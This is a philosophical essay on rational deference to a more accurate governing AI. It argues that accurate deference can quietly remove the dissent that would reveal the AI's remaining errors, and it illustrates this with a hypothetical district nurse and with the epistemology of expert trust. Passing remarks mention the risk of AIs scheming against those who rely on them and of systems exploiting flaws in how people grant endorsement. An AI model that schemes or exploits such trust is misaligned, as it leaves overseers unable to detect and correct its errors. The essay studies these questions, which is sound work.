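# Rational deference to a more accurate AI and the loss of dissent without manipulation

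## How a trusted AI could lose its critics without manipulating anyone

People get most of their beliefs from sources more reliable than their own judgment, such as a doctor or a tide table. Philosophers call it deference when someone adopts a source's judgment because it is that source's judgment, in place of what they would have concluded alone. Deference usually works well, but it raises a problem when the source is a governing AI, meaning an AI system whose judgments settle public decisions, either because the law gives it authority or because everyone follows its advice. The people who defer to such a system are also the people who might notice its mistakes. If each of them has good reason to trust the AI over their own opinion, each may stop objecting, and its remaining mistakes may go unreported even though nobody was lied to or pressured.

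In a hypothetical case, a governing AI sets every line of a region's health budget. One year it ends home visits to heart failure patients who have just left hospital, and pays for daily telephone checks instead. A district nurse who used to make those visits thinks the change is a mistake. Many of her patients are deaf or confused, or don't pick up, and she suspects the software logs an unanswered call as a patient with nothing to report.

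She also knows the AI's record. Every year auditors review a random sample of its old decisions and work out whether each did better than the alternative. The AI got 98 in 100 right. Nurses in her position, who answered the same questions beforehand, got 70 in 100. She uses these figures to work out how likely the AI is to be wrong when she disagrees with it. Suppose that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong. Over 1,000 yes-or-no budget lines, the two would disagree on 308. The AI would be right on 294 of those and she would be right on 14. So when they disagree, the chance that the AI is wrong is 14 in 308, or about 4.5 percent. She concludes that the AI has probably allowed for the telephones. She isn't afraid to object, but she no longer thinks the line is wrong, so she writes to no one.

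Her reasoning looks sound, but her disagreement is still useful to the auditors. Before she formed a view, the chance of a mistake in that line was 2 percent, and her disagreement more than doubles it. That increase is far too small to change what she should believe, but it can help an auditor choose which lines to check again. If someone like her spoke up at every disagreement, the auditors would have 308 complaints to read, covering 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes. She would have made the other six mistakes too. If she defers every time and says nothing, the auditors have no complaints, and any mistakes their random sample misses stay in the budget.

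### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. A person who knows that a source is far more accurate than they are should defer to it.
2. People know that the governing AI is far more accurate than they are.
3. A person who defers has no objection left to voice.
4. The governing AI still makes some errors that objections from outside would reveal.

Therefore those errors persist, though no one manipulated anyone and no one reasoned badly.

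The argument depends on two unstated assumptions. Premises 1 and 2 show only that people *should* defer. The conclusion that they do defer requires them to reason well and act on their reasoning. The argument also requires that nothing else reveals the errors, such as a larger audit or an investigation into a patient's death. Both assumptions seem fair for a thought experiment, but an engineer would first try to make the second one false.

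The more serious difficulty lies in the word "objection", which here means a public statement that a judgment or decision is wrong, or that whoever made it should not have made it in this way. The conclusion follows only if the objections that disappear in premise 3 are the same ones that would reveal the errors in premise 4. When the nurse defers, she gives up her belief that the line is wrong, so she can no longer sincerely say that it is. But a more modest statement might expose the mistake, such as "a third of my patients never answer the telephone". If she can accept the AI's judgment and still report that, then the statements lost in premise 3 are not the ones premise 4 depends on, and the errors need not persist. A defender of the argument has to say that the useful reports disappear along with the disagreement, perhaps because few people bother to report a fact that counts against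 a decision they have already accepted.

The match also has to hold for people and subjects. A patient's daughter who has never heard of the AI's record has no reason to defer to it, so she will complain as much as before. If her complaints are the ones that reveal errors, the nurse's silence does little damage.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a related but different and more familiar worry, "AI infallibility bias". According to the paper, AI systems will always appear unquestionably superior, so users defer uncritically and can end up worse off than with a human expert, whose fallibility is easier to detect. That may well happen, but it is a mistake on the users' part, and the nurse does not make it. She knows that the AI gets 2 lines in 100 wrong and has correctly estimated the chance that this line is one of them. Her case is more troubling because better training or warning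 labels would have nothing in her thinking to correct.

### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

A well-known earlier version of the first two premises appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asked which goals people should give to a machine far cleverer than themselves, and doubted that they could choose well. No ethical theory has majority support even among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier centuries accepted slavery and public torture, and the present one very likely has blind spots as bad. Building today's convictions into a powerful machine would build in their errors too. Bostrom therefore proposed letting the machine make part of the choice, and on page 211 he justified this with a "principle of epistemic deference". A future superintelligence will be better placed than people to find the truth, so its beliefs will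 "probably, on most topics" be right more often than human beliefs. He concluded, "We should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible."

The first half of this is close to premise 2, stated as a forecast, and the second half applies premise 1 to it. The principle has lost some of its hedging in retelling. *Principle of epistemic deference*, a 2022 reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, keeps "whenever feasible" but drops "probably, on most topics".

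The entry arguably kept the less important qualification. On its natural reading, "whenever feasible" exempts people who cannot find out what the superintelligence thinks or cannot act on it, but not a nurse who can read the AI's judgment on a screen. The restriction that might help her is in an endnote, where Bostrom says that people should keep their own view on topics where they have good reason to think it is more accurate. His example is what a person is thinking at a particular moment, if the machine cannot scan brains. The nurse could try to argue that her patients' telephones are such a topic. But Bostrom then partly withdraws the exception, adding that if the superintelligence has access to our opinions, we can let it judge when they deserve trust.

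That last step works only as long as people's opinions reach the AI. The nurse's opinion never does, because she dropped it before telling anyone, for the same reason the principle gives. Bostrom was writing about how to choose a superintelligence's goals, so it is little fault of his that the principle fits less well when an AI settles budget lines every year and each year's silence makes the next year's mistakes harder to find.

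Some people who work on AI safety also propose handing decisions to AI systems on a large scale. In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that as AI systems improve, avoiding deferring to them on more and more decisions becomes uncompetitive and eventually infeasible. He means more than adopting the AIs' beliefs. The AIs would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. One of his conditions for this to go well is that the AIs are not scheming against the people who rely on them. The governing AI in the nurse's region meets that condition, but still nobody hears about her worry over the telephones.

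### Why true evidence of accuracy is not manipulation

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough families: manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, and as pressure. The claim that "no one manipulated anyone" holds only if the nurse's case doesn't count as manipulation under any of them.

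The case seems free of manipulation on the first family of accounts. The auditors' figures influenced her through her reasoning, since she did arithmetic with them. Some writers in this family define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, but the record here is public. Trickery accounts require someone to lead the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to its object, but her beliefs about the AI's accuracy and her own are both true. She isn't under pressure either, because nobody will sulk, nag or dismiss her if she complains.

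However, one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of manipulation resembles the nurse's case. It is making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice, which is commonly called gaslighting. From outside, the nurse looks just like a victim of it, because she had a firm opinion, learned something about her own reliability, and gave way. But gaslighting works by giving the target a faulty assessment of how reliable her judgment is, and the nurse was told correctly that nurses are right 70 times in 100 on such questions. If somebody had told her the figure was 40 to get her to give way, that would have been gaslighting, even though she would have deferred in either case.

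Choosing which true information to present can be manipulative, as the encyclopedia notes of food labels and advertising. An AI ministry that published the AI's record on hospital purchasing, where it does very well, but held back its record on home care would steer its readers without saying anything false. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Michael Klenk's account, on which manipulation doesn't require an intention to mislead, only influencing people by some method without caring whether it shows them real reasons. Officials who publicised the AI's record purely because complaints fell whenever they did so might qualify. The argument therefore assumes that the record is complete on the kind of question at issue and that people receive it as evidence. This assumption is demanding but coherent. If it fails, the errors may still persist, but someone would be to blame for them.

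The nurse stays silent because she no longer believes there is anything to object to. People silenced by a threat still disagree and will object once the threat is gone, but no guarantee of free speech will bring out an objection that the nurse does not have.

### What objections are for

The difference between accuracy and calibration explains why it matters to lose the objections of people who are usually wrong when they disagree with the AI. Accuracy, for judgments that are simply right or wrong, is how often they are right. Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. Of all the things a well-calibrated source calls 90 percent likely, nine in ten happen. A source can have one of these qualities without the other. For example, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on three days in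 ten, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Suppose the governing AI does very well on both counts and attaches 98 percent confidence to every line of the budget. Everyone then knows that about 2 lines in 100 are wrong, but not which ones, because the stated confidence is the same for every line. Finding the errors requires a signal from another source that varies from line to line, such as the nurse's disagreement. That signal is poor, since 294 of 308 disagreements are false alarms, but about 4.5 percent of the lines the nurse disputes are wrong, compared with 2 percent of all lines.

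John Stuart Mill made the general case for such signals in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that isn't self-evident, and that the hundredth is only comparatively better. If human opinion is nevertheless mostly sound, he argued, it is because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience alone is not enough, since "very few facts are able to tell their own story". He concluded that we can rely on anyone's judgment only while the means of correcting it are kept constantly at hand. Even if ordinary believers leave objections to trained experts, he says in effect, the experts cannot answer an objection that nobody has voiced.

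Mill does not explain why a very capable judge would need correction from much less capable ones. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) proposes that different judges look for different things. It calls differences between minds a form of "distributed error detection". One person is alert to bodily risk, another to a fragile institution, and a fact that everybody has observed may affect only some people's conclusions. The telephone example fits this fairly well, because the unanswered calls are in the AI's data but count there as nothing to report. The paper is a theoretical preprint, so it makes premise 4 plausible but does not measure how often this would happen.

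It is harder to say whether Mill would object to what happens in the nurse's region. His main targets were law and public feeling, and neither is silencing her. He wrote that the beliefs we have most warrant for rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded", and he allowed that if nobody takes up the challenge, we have still done the best that human reason allows. The region meets that standard, since anyone may write to the auditors. But silence is reassuring only if people who saw a flaw would have said so. If they keep quiet because they trust the AI, they would be just as quiet about a bad budget line as about a good one, so a year without complaints is no evidence that the budget is sound.

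Mill saw at least part of this. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improved, and thought this beneficial where the doctrines are true but "dangerous and noxious" where they are false. A governing AI with a 2 percent error rate produces agreement of both kinds, far more of it beneficial, and the two look the same. Losing some dissent may also make further dissent less likely. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study in which people took advice from several AIs, found that a single dissenting voice could weaken the majority's influence and encourage participants to reconsider their own judgments. The advisers were AIs, so the result applies only loosely to nurses. But if something similar holds among colleagues, the first nurse to keep quiet makes it a little more likely that the second will too.

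## What it means to defer to an expert

Under premise 1, a person who knows that a source is far more accurate than they are should defer to it. This is clear enough when the source answers yes or no. But experts often give probabilities and estimates, and some doubt their own competence. So premise 1 needs a rule for how far a person's opinion should move towards the expert's.

### Copying the expert's probability

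The simplest rule is to copy the expert. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines someone who opens a weather app and finds, to their complete surprise, a 30 percent chance that a hurricane will strike London on Thursday. If they treat the app as an expert on the weather, they should now think a hurricane 30 percent likely too. In symbols, where H is the claim and x is whatever probability the expert gives it:

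P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

The vertical bar means "given that". Philosophers call rules of this form Reflection principles. Some define an expert as someone whose probabilities a person would adopt just from learning them, a definition Roussos traces to Gaifman.

Under ordinary probability theory, a person can treat the app's report as one more piece of evidence instead of copying it. They would then need to estimate how likely the app was to show 30 percent if a hurricane was coming and how likely if it wasn't, and combine these estimates with their earlier opinion about hurricanes in London. Roussos objects that few people have views on such likelihoods, and he finds it odd that a layperson's ignorant starting opinion should still affect the result after a reliable expert has spoken. Copying avoids both problems, and it is plainly right if the expert is calibrated.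 Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but Roussos thinks people should still expect to do better by copying them than by keeping their own prior guesses, since they don't know in which direction the experts' figures are off.

The rule breaks down when the expert is unsure of being the expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such an expert modest. To see the problem, imagine that a region has two forecasting systems, North and South. One of them is the better system, nobody knows which, and "the expert" means whichever it is. North puts the chance that North is better at 90 percent. South puts the chance that South is better at 80 percent, which leaves 20 percent for North. (The figures come from the paper, which leaves the two possibilities abstract.) A person who starts out at 50-50 now tries to follow Reflection:

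1. She learns that the expert's probability for "North is the better system" is 90 percent.
2. Reflection requires her to copy it, so she should be 90 percent sure that North is better.
3. But South's figure for that claim is 20 percent, so only North could be the source of the 90. She has in effect learned that North is the expert.
4. Given that North is the better system, the probability that North is the better system is 100 percent.

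She would have to be 90 percent sure and 100 percent sure of the same thing. The same contradiction arises whenever a candidate might be the expert but isn't certain that it is. A person who followed Reflection on every question could therefore defer only to experts she was certain had no doubt about being the expert. She couldn't defer to a governing AI that left open whether some other system was the better judge, and it is hard to see why that doubt should make the AI deserve less trust.

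One repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion that the expert *would* have on learning that it is the expert. North would then be 100 percent sure that North is better, which agrees with step 4, so the contradiction disappears. But New Reflection is too permissive. Suppose each system instead gave 80 percent to the *other* one being better. Whichever system was the expert would then favor the wrong one. The person can still satisfy New Reflection, because either system would correct its mistake on learning that it was the expert. She would count as deferring to a source whose actual opinions she knows to be misleading.

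### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, to defer to an expert is to prefer that the expert make one's decisions, whatever those decisions are, as if granting power of attorney. They then ask how a person's opinions must relate to the expert's for this preference to make sense. Their answer is a principle they call Total Trust. On learning that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least some value, the person's own estimate should be at least that value too:

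Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Here Eπ is the person's estimate and E is the expert's, whatever it turns out to be. An estimate is an average of the values the quantity might take, weighted by their probabilities. A yes-or-no claim counts as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so an estimate of it is the probability that it is true.

The two forecasting systems pass this test. Let X be 1 if North is better and 0 if South is. The expert's estimate of X is 0.9 if North is better and 0.2 if South is.

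- For any t up to 0.2, the expert's estimate is sure to be at least t, so the person learns nothing. She stays at 0.5, which is above t anyway.
- For any t above 0.2 and up to 0.9, only North's estimate is high enough. She concludes that North is better, and her estimate rises to 1.
- For any t above 0.9, neither system's estimate is high enough, so the case never comes up.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that South is better, for which the expert's two possible figures are 0.8 and 0.1. Any other quantity in this small example is one of these two claims rescaled, so she totally trusts the expert, even though she ends up at 1 when the expert's figure is 0.9. Reflection failed because it required her to match that figure exactly.

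She also does well by handing over her decisions. Suppose a bet wins her £1 if North is better and loses her £5 if South is. At 50-50 she expects to lose £2, so she would refuse it. If the expert chooses for her and the expert is North, it takes the bet and she wins £1. If the expert is South, it turns the bet down and she loses nothing. Handing over the choice is therefore worth 50p to her on average. If the possible loss is £20 instead, both systems refuse the bet, as she would, so she is no worse off for handing over the choice.

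The principle covers all quantities because covering only yes-or-no claims isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possibilities in which a person follows the expert across every threshold of probability, for every claim, and still shouldn't let it decide whether she takes a gamble. The gamble pays 29 in the first possibility, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. She gives these probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent, so she expects to lose 0.26. But the gamble looks profitable under every opinion she thinks the expert might have, so she is certain that the expert would take it. Public budgets consist largely of quantities, such as costs and days in hospital. Someone could therefore trust a governing AI on each yes-or-no question about the budget and still have reason to reject its spending.

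The paper's main result is that a person has Total Trust in an expert exactly when she would rather let it make any decision for her, and exactly when she expects its estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable, in the technical sense, if anyone scored by it expects her own probabilities to do better than any particular alternative set, so she can't improve her expected score by reporting something she doesn't believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the distance between a probability and the truth.

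Choosing what to believe is itself a decision, with accuracy as the payoff, so anyone who would hand over every decision to the expert must expect it to be more accurate. Such a person must also satisfy Total Trust. Suppose she doesn't, because on learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least 10 she would put X at only 8. If the choice is between X and a fixed sum just under 10, the expert would choose X whenever its estimate was 10 or more. She thinks X is worth only 8 in those cases, so she would rather take the fixed sum herself than let the expert choose. Molinari (2023) later gave a simpler proof of the link with accuracy in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*. He measures an opinion's inaccuracy by the losing gambles it makes look acceptable and the winning gambles it makes look unacceptable.

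On this reading of "more accurate", premise 1 is very nearly a theorem. A person who expected an expert to do better on every reasonable measure but refused to defer would be inconsistent. Expecting it to do better on just one measure isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues show that someone can expect an expert to get a better Brier score and still have no reason to trust it in this sense. The nurse in the health budget case knows only one measure of the AI's accuracy, the share of decisions it got right. A very high share makes a strong case for deferring on ordinary questions, but it doesn't prove that she should let the AI take every bet on her behalf.

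### Whose goals the expert serves

Giving someone power of attorney is safe only if they will pursue the client's goals. Dorst and colleagues assume this in their definitions, where each option is valued by what it is worth to the person deferring, and the expert supplies only probabilities. The assumption is harmless for a weather app, because the user decides how much they mind getting wet.

A governing AI makes one decision for many people who want different things. Suppose it estimates that replacing home visits with telephone checks will save £2 million a year and cause 40 more emergency readmissions. A nurse can fully trust both figures and think the saving isn't worth the readmissions, while the region's finance director trusts them just as fully and thinks it is. The AI can't choose in line with both of them. If it weighs money against readmissions as the director would, its accuracy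 gives the nurse no reason to prefer its decision to her own. The paper's slogan, "deferring opinions is deferring decisions", therefore applies to her only for decisions that the AI would make with her priorities.

The nurse's figures about the AI's record depend on the same assumption. The auditors needed some standard of "better" to compare each decision with its alternative. If their standard differs from the nurse's, the figure of 98 in 100 doesn't measure how often the AI is right by hers.

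People could also defer about values. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay on AI alignment, defines a relation called endorsement, in which one party expects to adopt another's beliefs on learning them. It extends the idea to decisions and to judgments of how good an outcome is. So the nurse might endorse the AI's view of how bad a readmission is. But she would need evidence that it judges such things better than she does, and a record of good forecasts doesn't show that. The essay also points out that people make mistakes about what to endorse, and that a system designed to maximise their endorsement would probably exploit flaws in how they grant it.

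Redwood Research's proposal would keep humans in control of longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how Earth should be governed. Value judgments would be hard to separate from factual ones in a health budget, where a single figure can combine a forecast with a view about what matters. Premise 1 is much easier to defend for questions of fact, such as whether patients on telephone checks will go back into hospital more often.

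### Deferring on some questions and not others

Everything so far has concerned global deference, or deferring to an expert on every question. Most real deference is local, meaning it covers only some questions. Dorst and colleagues give the example of someone who defers to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Even a wiser version of oneself may be an expert on only some things. *Legitimate Deliberation* gives the example of not deferring to oneself a year from now about what one had for lunch yesterday.

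Total Trust can easily be restricted to a particular question by applying it only to quantities that the question's answer settles. The link with accuracy still holds, because Dorst and colleagues prove it for one quantity at a time. For the link with decisions, they say that someone who would let the expert make every decision that depends on a question must also totally trust the expert about that question, but in 2021 they could only conjecture the reverse.

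Local deference also leaves a person room to correct the expert, even if the expert is completely sure of its own expertise. Suppose there are four equally likely cases. In the first, a claim is true and the expert is certain it is true. In the fourth, the claim is false and the expert is certain it is false. In the second and third, the expert considers the claim 60 percent likely, but it is true only in the second. Someone who learns that the expert's figure is exactly 60 percent should think the claim 50 percent likely, so she doesn't copy the expert's figure. If she learns only that the figure is at least 60 percent, the claim is true in two of the three remaining cases, so her own figure becomes 67 percent, as Total Trust requires. If she learns that it is at most 60 percent, her figure falls to 33 percent, which is also consistent with Total Trust. She is right to prefer the expert's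 judgment to her original one, even though she should adjust it when she learns that the expert's figure is exactly 60 percent.

Premise 1 is believable only as a claim about local deference. An AI in the nurse's region may do far better than nurses on budget lines in general, but worse on the few lines that depend on which patients answer the telephone. Whether she should defer to it on a particular line depends on its accuracy on lines of that kind.

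### One person's disagreement with the AI

Total Trust describes how a person's opinion should move when she learns what the expert thinks, but not how far it should move if she has already reached the opposite view. To work that out, she can treat both opinions as readings from instruments of known reliability. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) explores whether people should regard themselves this way, as a third party would regard two thermometers, and finds difficulties in the idea. It is still a natural starting point for a person with a measured track record, and the nurse did much the same with the auditors' figures.

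An AI and a person each answer a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. The AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, the person is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI answers yes and the person answers no.

- If the true answer is yes, the AI is right and she is wrong. The probability of that combination is 0.999 × 0.2 = 0.1998.
- If the true answer is no, the AI is wrong and she is right. The probability of that combination is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008.

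Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now proportional to these two numbers. So the chance that the AI is wrong is 0.0008 ÷ (0.1998 + 0.0008), or about 0.4 percent, which means she would be right in about one of every 250 disagreements like this one.

Multiplying odds gives the same answer more quickly. The odds that the AI errs are 1 to 999, and the odds that she is right are 4 to 1, so once they disagree the odds that the AI is wrong are 4 to 999. If she is instead someone who is right 99 percent of the time when she feels sure, the odds that she is right are 99 to 1. The odds that the AI is wrong are then 99 to 999, a chance of about 9 percent. The table shows how the chance that the AI is wrong changes with its accuracy.

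| AI's accuracy | Person right 80% of the time disagrees | Person right 99% of the time disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 92% |
| 98% | 7.5% | 67% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 0.04% | 1% |

Once the AI's errors are rare, making them ten times rarer makes the less accurate person about ten times less likely to be right when she disagrees with it. The second column shows that a person should stick to her answer only if she is more accurate than the AI on questions of that kind. If both are right 99 percent of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, even someone who is almost never wrong when she feels sure should believe it, although a 9 percent chance that it is wrong is too large to ignore. The real chance may be lower, because people tend to feel sure about easy questions, and the AI probably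 does better than its average on those. If it is right 99.99 percent of the time on the questions she feels sure about, the chance that it is wrong when they disagree drops to 1 percent.

The assumption of independent errors matters little when only one person disagrees with the AI. Suppose the person who is right 80 percent of the time were right on every question the AI got wrong. In 1,000 questions they would disagree on 201. The AI would be wrong on one of those and right on the other 200, so the chance that it was wrong when they disagreed would rise only from 0.4 percent, under independence, to 0.5 percent. Her disagreement is weak evidence because she makes so many mistakes of her own, and no pattern in the AI's mistakes can change that. Independence matters much more when many people disagree with the AI at once.

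The assumption of even prior odds matters more. Suppose the question is whether a patient has a condition that affects one person in 100, and that both parties are as accurate on patients with the condition as on those without it. When the AI answers yes, it is wrong about 9 percent of the time even before anyone disagrees, because healthy patients are much more common. If the 80-percent person says no, the chance that the AI is wrong rises to about 28 percent. She should still side with the AI, but much less firmly. So a person's doubts deserve more weight when the AI reports something that is rarely true.

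An AI with a high overall record can still be less reliable on some kinds of question. If it is right 99.9 percent of the time overall, but half of its errors fall within one percent of its questions, it is right only 95 percent of the time on those questions. When the 80-percent person disagrees with it on one of them, she would be correct about 17 percent of the time. Calibrated deference means relying on a source exactly as much as its reliability on that kind of question warrants, so she should defer less if she knows she is facing such a question, but the overall record alone gives her no reason to.

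In the ordinary case, then, calibrated deference is almost complete. The person should be 99.9 percent sure of the AI's answer if she had formed no opinion, and 99.6 percent sure if she had formed the opposite opinion.

Strictly speaking, the remaining gap means that she does not totally trust the AI. When she learns that its probability for yes is 99.9 percent, she moves to 99.6, which is below the threshold. The difference would matter for a lopsided bet, such as one that wins £1 if the answer is yes and loses £499 if it is no. That bet is good at 99.9 percent and bad at 99.6 percent, so she shouldn't let the AI take it for her. Her probability differs from the AI's because she has evidence it lacks, which is her own opinion. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that people who defer completely to an adviser's judgment but have extra evidence should believe roughly what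 they expect the adviser would believe if it had that evidence too. If the AI learned that someone with her record disagreed, it would lower its own figure to 99.6 percent, so by this principle she is deferring to it completely.

In this calculation she counts her own opinion as evidence alongside the AI's. *Epistemic Deference to AI* recommends weighing the two in roughly this way. Other philosophers think she should set her own opinion aside, which on this question would leave her at 99.9 percent, a difference of three-tenths of a percentage point.

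## Whether an expert's judgment replaces a person's own reasons

Suppose a patient has read about her illness and concluded that she doesn't need an operation, but an excellent surgeon tells her that she does. On the preemption view, the surgeon's judgment replaces the patient's own reasons, so she should believe that she needs the operation simply because the surgeon believes it. On the total evidence view, the surgeon's judgment is one very strong reason, which she should weigh together with her own. Although the two views often recommend nearly the same degree of confidence, the difference between them matters for premise 3, which says that a person who defers has no objection left to voice. The premise looks easy to defend if the patient's reasons now count for nothing, but she may still have something worth saying if the surgeon's judgment merely outweighs them.

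### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz developed preemption as an account of political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. On her account, a person should treat someone as an epistemic authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out herself. The authority's belief then replaces her other reasons as the basis for her own belief, though she still has those reasons. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, repeats Zagzebski's comparison with stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. He may be in a hurry and dread the fine, but neither affects his decision.

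Raz also supplied the main argument for preemption. Suppose someone is wrong more often than an authority on some range of questions. She makes up her own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. When the extra weight leads her to adopt the authority's answer, she errs as rarely as the authority does. On the other questions, she still follows her own judgment and errs as often as before. So she can match the authority only by following it every time. The argument's premises are that someone who always follows the authority will be exactly as accurate as it is, and that someone who sometimes departs from it will be less accurate.

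Following the authority every time clearly makes a person as accurate as it is, and in the nurse's case departing from it looks like a bad idea. She gets 980 of the 1,000 budget lines right if she always follows the AI, but only about 952 if she backs her own opinion in a tenth of their disagreements, picked at random. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. People tend to guess green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right on only about 62.5 percent of flashes, while rats always pick green and are right on 75 percent.

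Lackey objects that this supports following the authority, not replacing one's own reasons. A person could keep weighing all her reasons but give the authority's judgment so much weight that it always wins. She would then do as well as the rats. This seems right, so a track record can show which answer a person should accept without showing what she should do with her reasons against it.

Lackey also denies that departing from the authority must make a person less accurate. Someone could follow it except when she is certain that it is wrong or when what it says is highly doubtful. A defender of preemption can reply that this policy works only if she can tell when the authority is wrong, and that if she can, she is better placed than it on those questions, so it isn't her authority there. This is fair, but it limits the argument for preemption to questions on which the authority is better,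 and she still has to know which those are. Feeling certain isn't enough, because she gains by overruling the authority only if she is more accurate than it on the questions where she feels certain.

A person should also rarely be completely certain that the authority is better placed than she is. This uncertainty lets her own opinion back in. One simple rule is to take a weighted average:

new opinion = (chance that the AI is better placed) × (its opinion) + (chance that it isn't) × (her own opinion)

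Suppose the AI considers a claim 99.9 percent likely, she considers it 20 percent likely, and she is 99 percent sure that the AI is better placed to judge it. Her new figure is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 99.1 percent. If she were completely sure that the AI was better placed, her own opinion would not affect the result, as preemption requires. So if accuracy is all that matters, preemption is correct for someone with no doubts about the authority, and the total evidence view is correct for everyone else, although the difference is usually small. This calculation assumes that she has no evidence the AI lacks.

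### Evidence the expert has already weighed

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption differently, arguing that an expert's judgment shows a layperson that somebody better at the task has already assessed her evidence. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann compares this to looking at widgets that seem red. If a trustworthy colleague says that a red lamp is shining on them, the observer learns nothing about their real colour but can no longer use their appearance as evidence of it.

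In Grundmann's main example, a pupil learns that Einstein denied that two events must either be simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests the opposite, but Einstein had that kind of experience too, and he was far better at judging what it showed. If she adds her experience to his verdict, she will end up at least slightly less confident than he was. She has good reason to think that his confidence was the rational response to all the evidence, including hers, so any departure from it is probably a mistake. Someone who adds her own judgment to an expert's might also count some evidence twice. If a doctor has read a scan and is 86 percent sure of a diagnosis, a patient who adds her own impression of the scan might reach 90 percent, even though both judgments rest on the same scan.

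The argument does not hold if the layperson has reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on something outside the expert's field, or that more than one response to the evidence would be rational. The nurse's suspicion about unanswered calls might count as evidence the AI lacks, although the AI's good record persuaded her that it had probably taken the calls into account.

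In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) asks what entitles a layperson to assume that the expert has considered the layperson's own reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight that passed a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and set off without explaining why. Bocheński eventually followed, but it is unclear from the story whether the instructor knew his reasons for the original plan.

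In such cases it usually makes sense to hand the evidence over. An amateur detective who finds a clue the police have missed may not be able to tell which suspect it points to, because that depends on the rest of the police file. He would do best to give the inspector the clue and then believe whatever she concludes. The nurse could do the same, provided that somebody will pass on what she knows and she still thinks it is worth mentioning.

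Constantin and Grundmann also accept that an expert has no special authority where a layperson's method is just as good. For example, anyone can look up on a clear night and see whether a predicted comet is visible. Jäger finds it odd that the astronomer would then seem to lose her authority even over someone who found the comet exactly where she had predicted. But the basic point is sound, and it supports the nurse, who can tell as well as any AI whether a patient has picked up the telephone.

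Defenders of the total evidence view go further and hold that a person's reasons remain useful even when the expert has considered them. Katherine Dormandy argues, in Jäger's summary, that an expert's belief together with a separate reason for the same conclusion supports it better than the expert's belief alone. But a patient's reason adds nothing if the doctor's verdict already reflects it perfectly, just as a second newspaper adds no evidence if it prints the same agency report as the first. Experts don't weigh evidence perfectly, though, so a second assessment of the same evidence can still catch a mistake.

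Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, uses cases of this kind to object to preemption. A patient called Fiona sees an experienced physician and an intern, who examine the same test results independently. Fiona should be at least slightly more confident in the physician's diagnosis if the intern agrees than if she had seen only the physician, and slightly less confident if the intern disagrees. Preemption can't explain either change, because the intern isn't yet an expert and so, on that view, her opinion carries no weight once the physician has spoken. Leonard gives no figures, but suppose there are two equally likely conditions, the physician is right 95 percent of the time and the intern 85 percent, and their errors are independent. The chance that the physician is right is then about 99 percent if the intern agrees and 77 percent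 if she doesn't.

Leonard's example has a weakness because the physician hears the intern's opinion before giving her own. If the physician properly took that opinion into account, Fiona would be counting it twice. The nurse's case avoids this problem because the AI never received the nurse's opinion and so can't have taken it into account.

### Outrageous advice and predatory experts

In the best-known test of preemption, a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Zagzebski says the patient can stop judging the doctor to be an authority, because he is surer that nobody should take so many pills than he is of the doctor's competence. Lackey replies that the patient can see the advice as absurd only by weighing it against what he knows about pills, which preemption requires him to set aside. In her view, if the real rule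 is to follow an authority until one has strong evidence against its authority, then following the rule means weighing evidence.

Part of the dispute depends on how one reads the rule "if you regard her as an authority, believe her." A person can obey it either by believing her or by ceasing to regard her as an authority. The patient might choose by comparing probabilities. If he thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that he has misjudged the doctor, and a one in a million chance that he ought to take 4,000 pills an hour, he should stop trusting the doctor on this matter.

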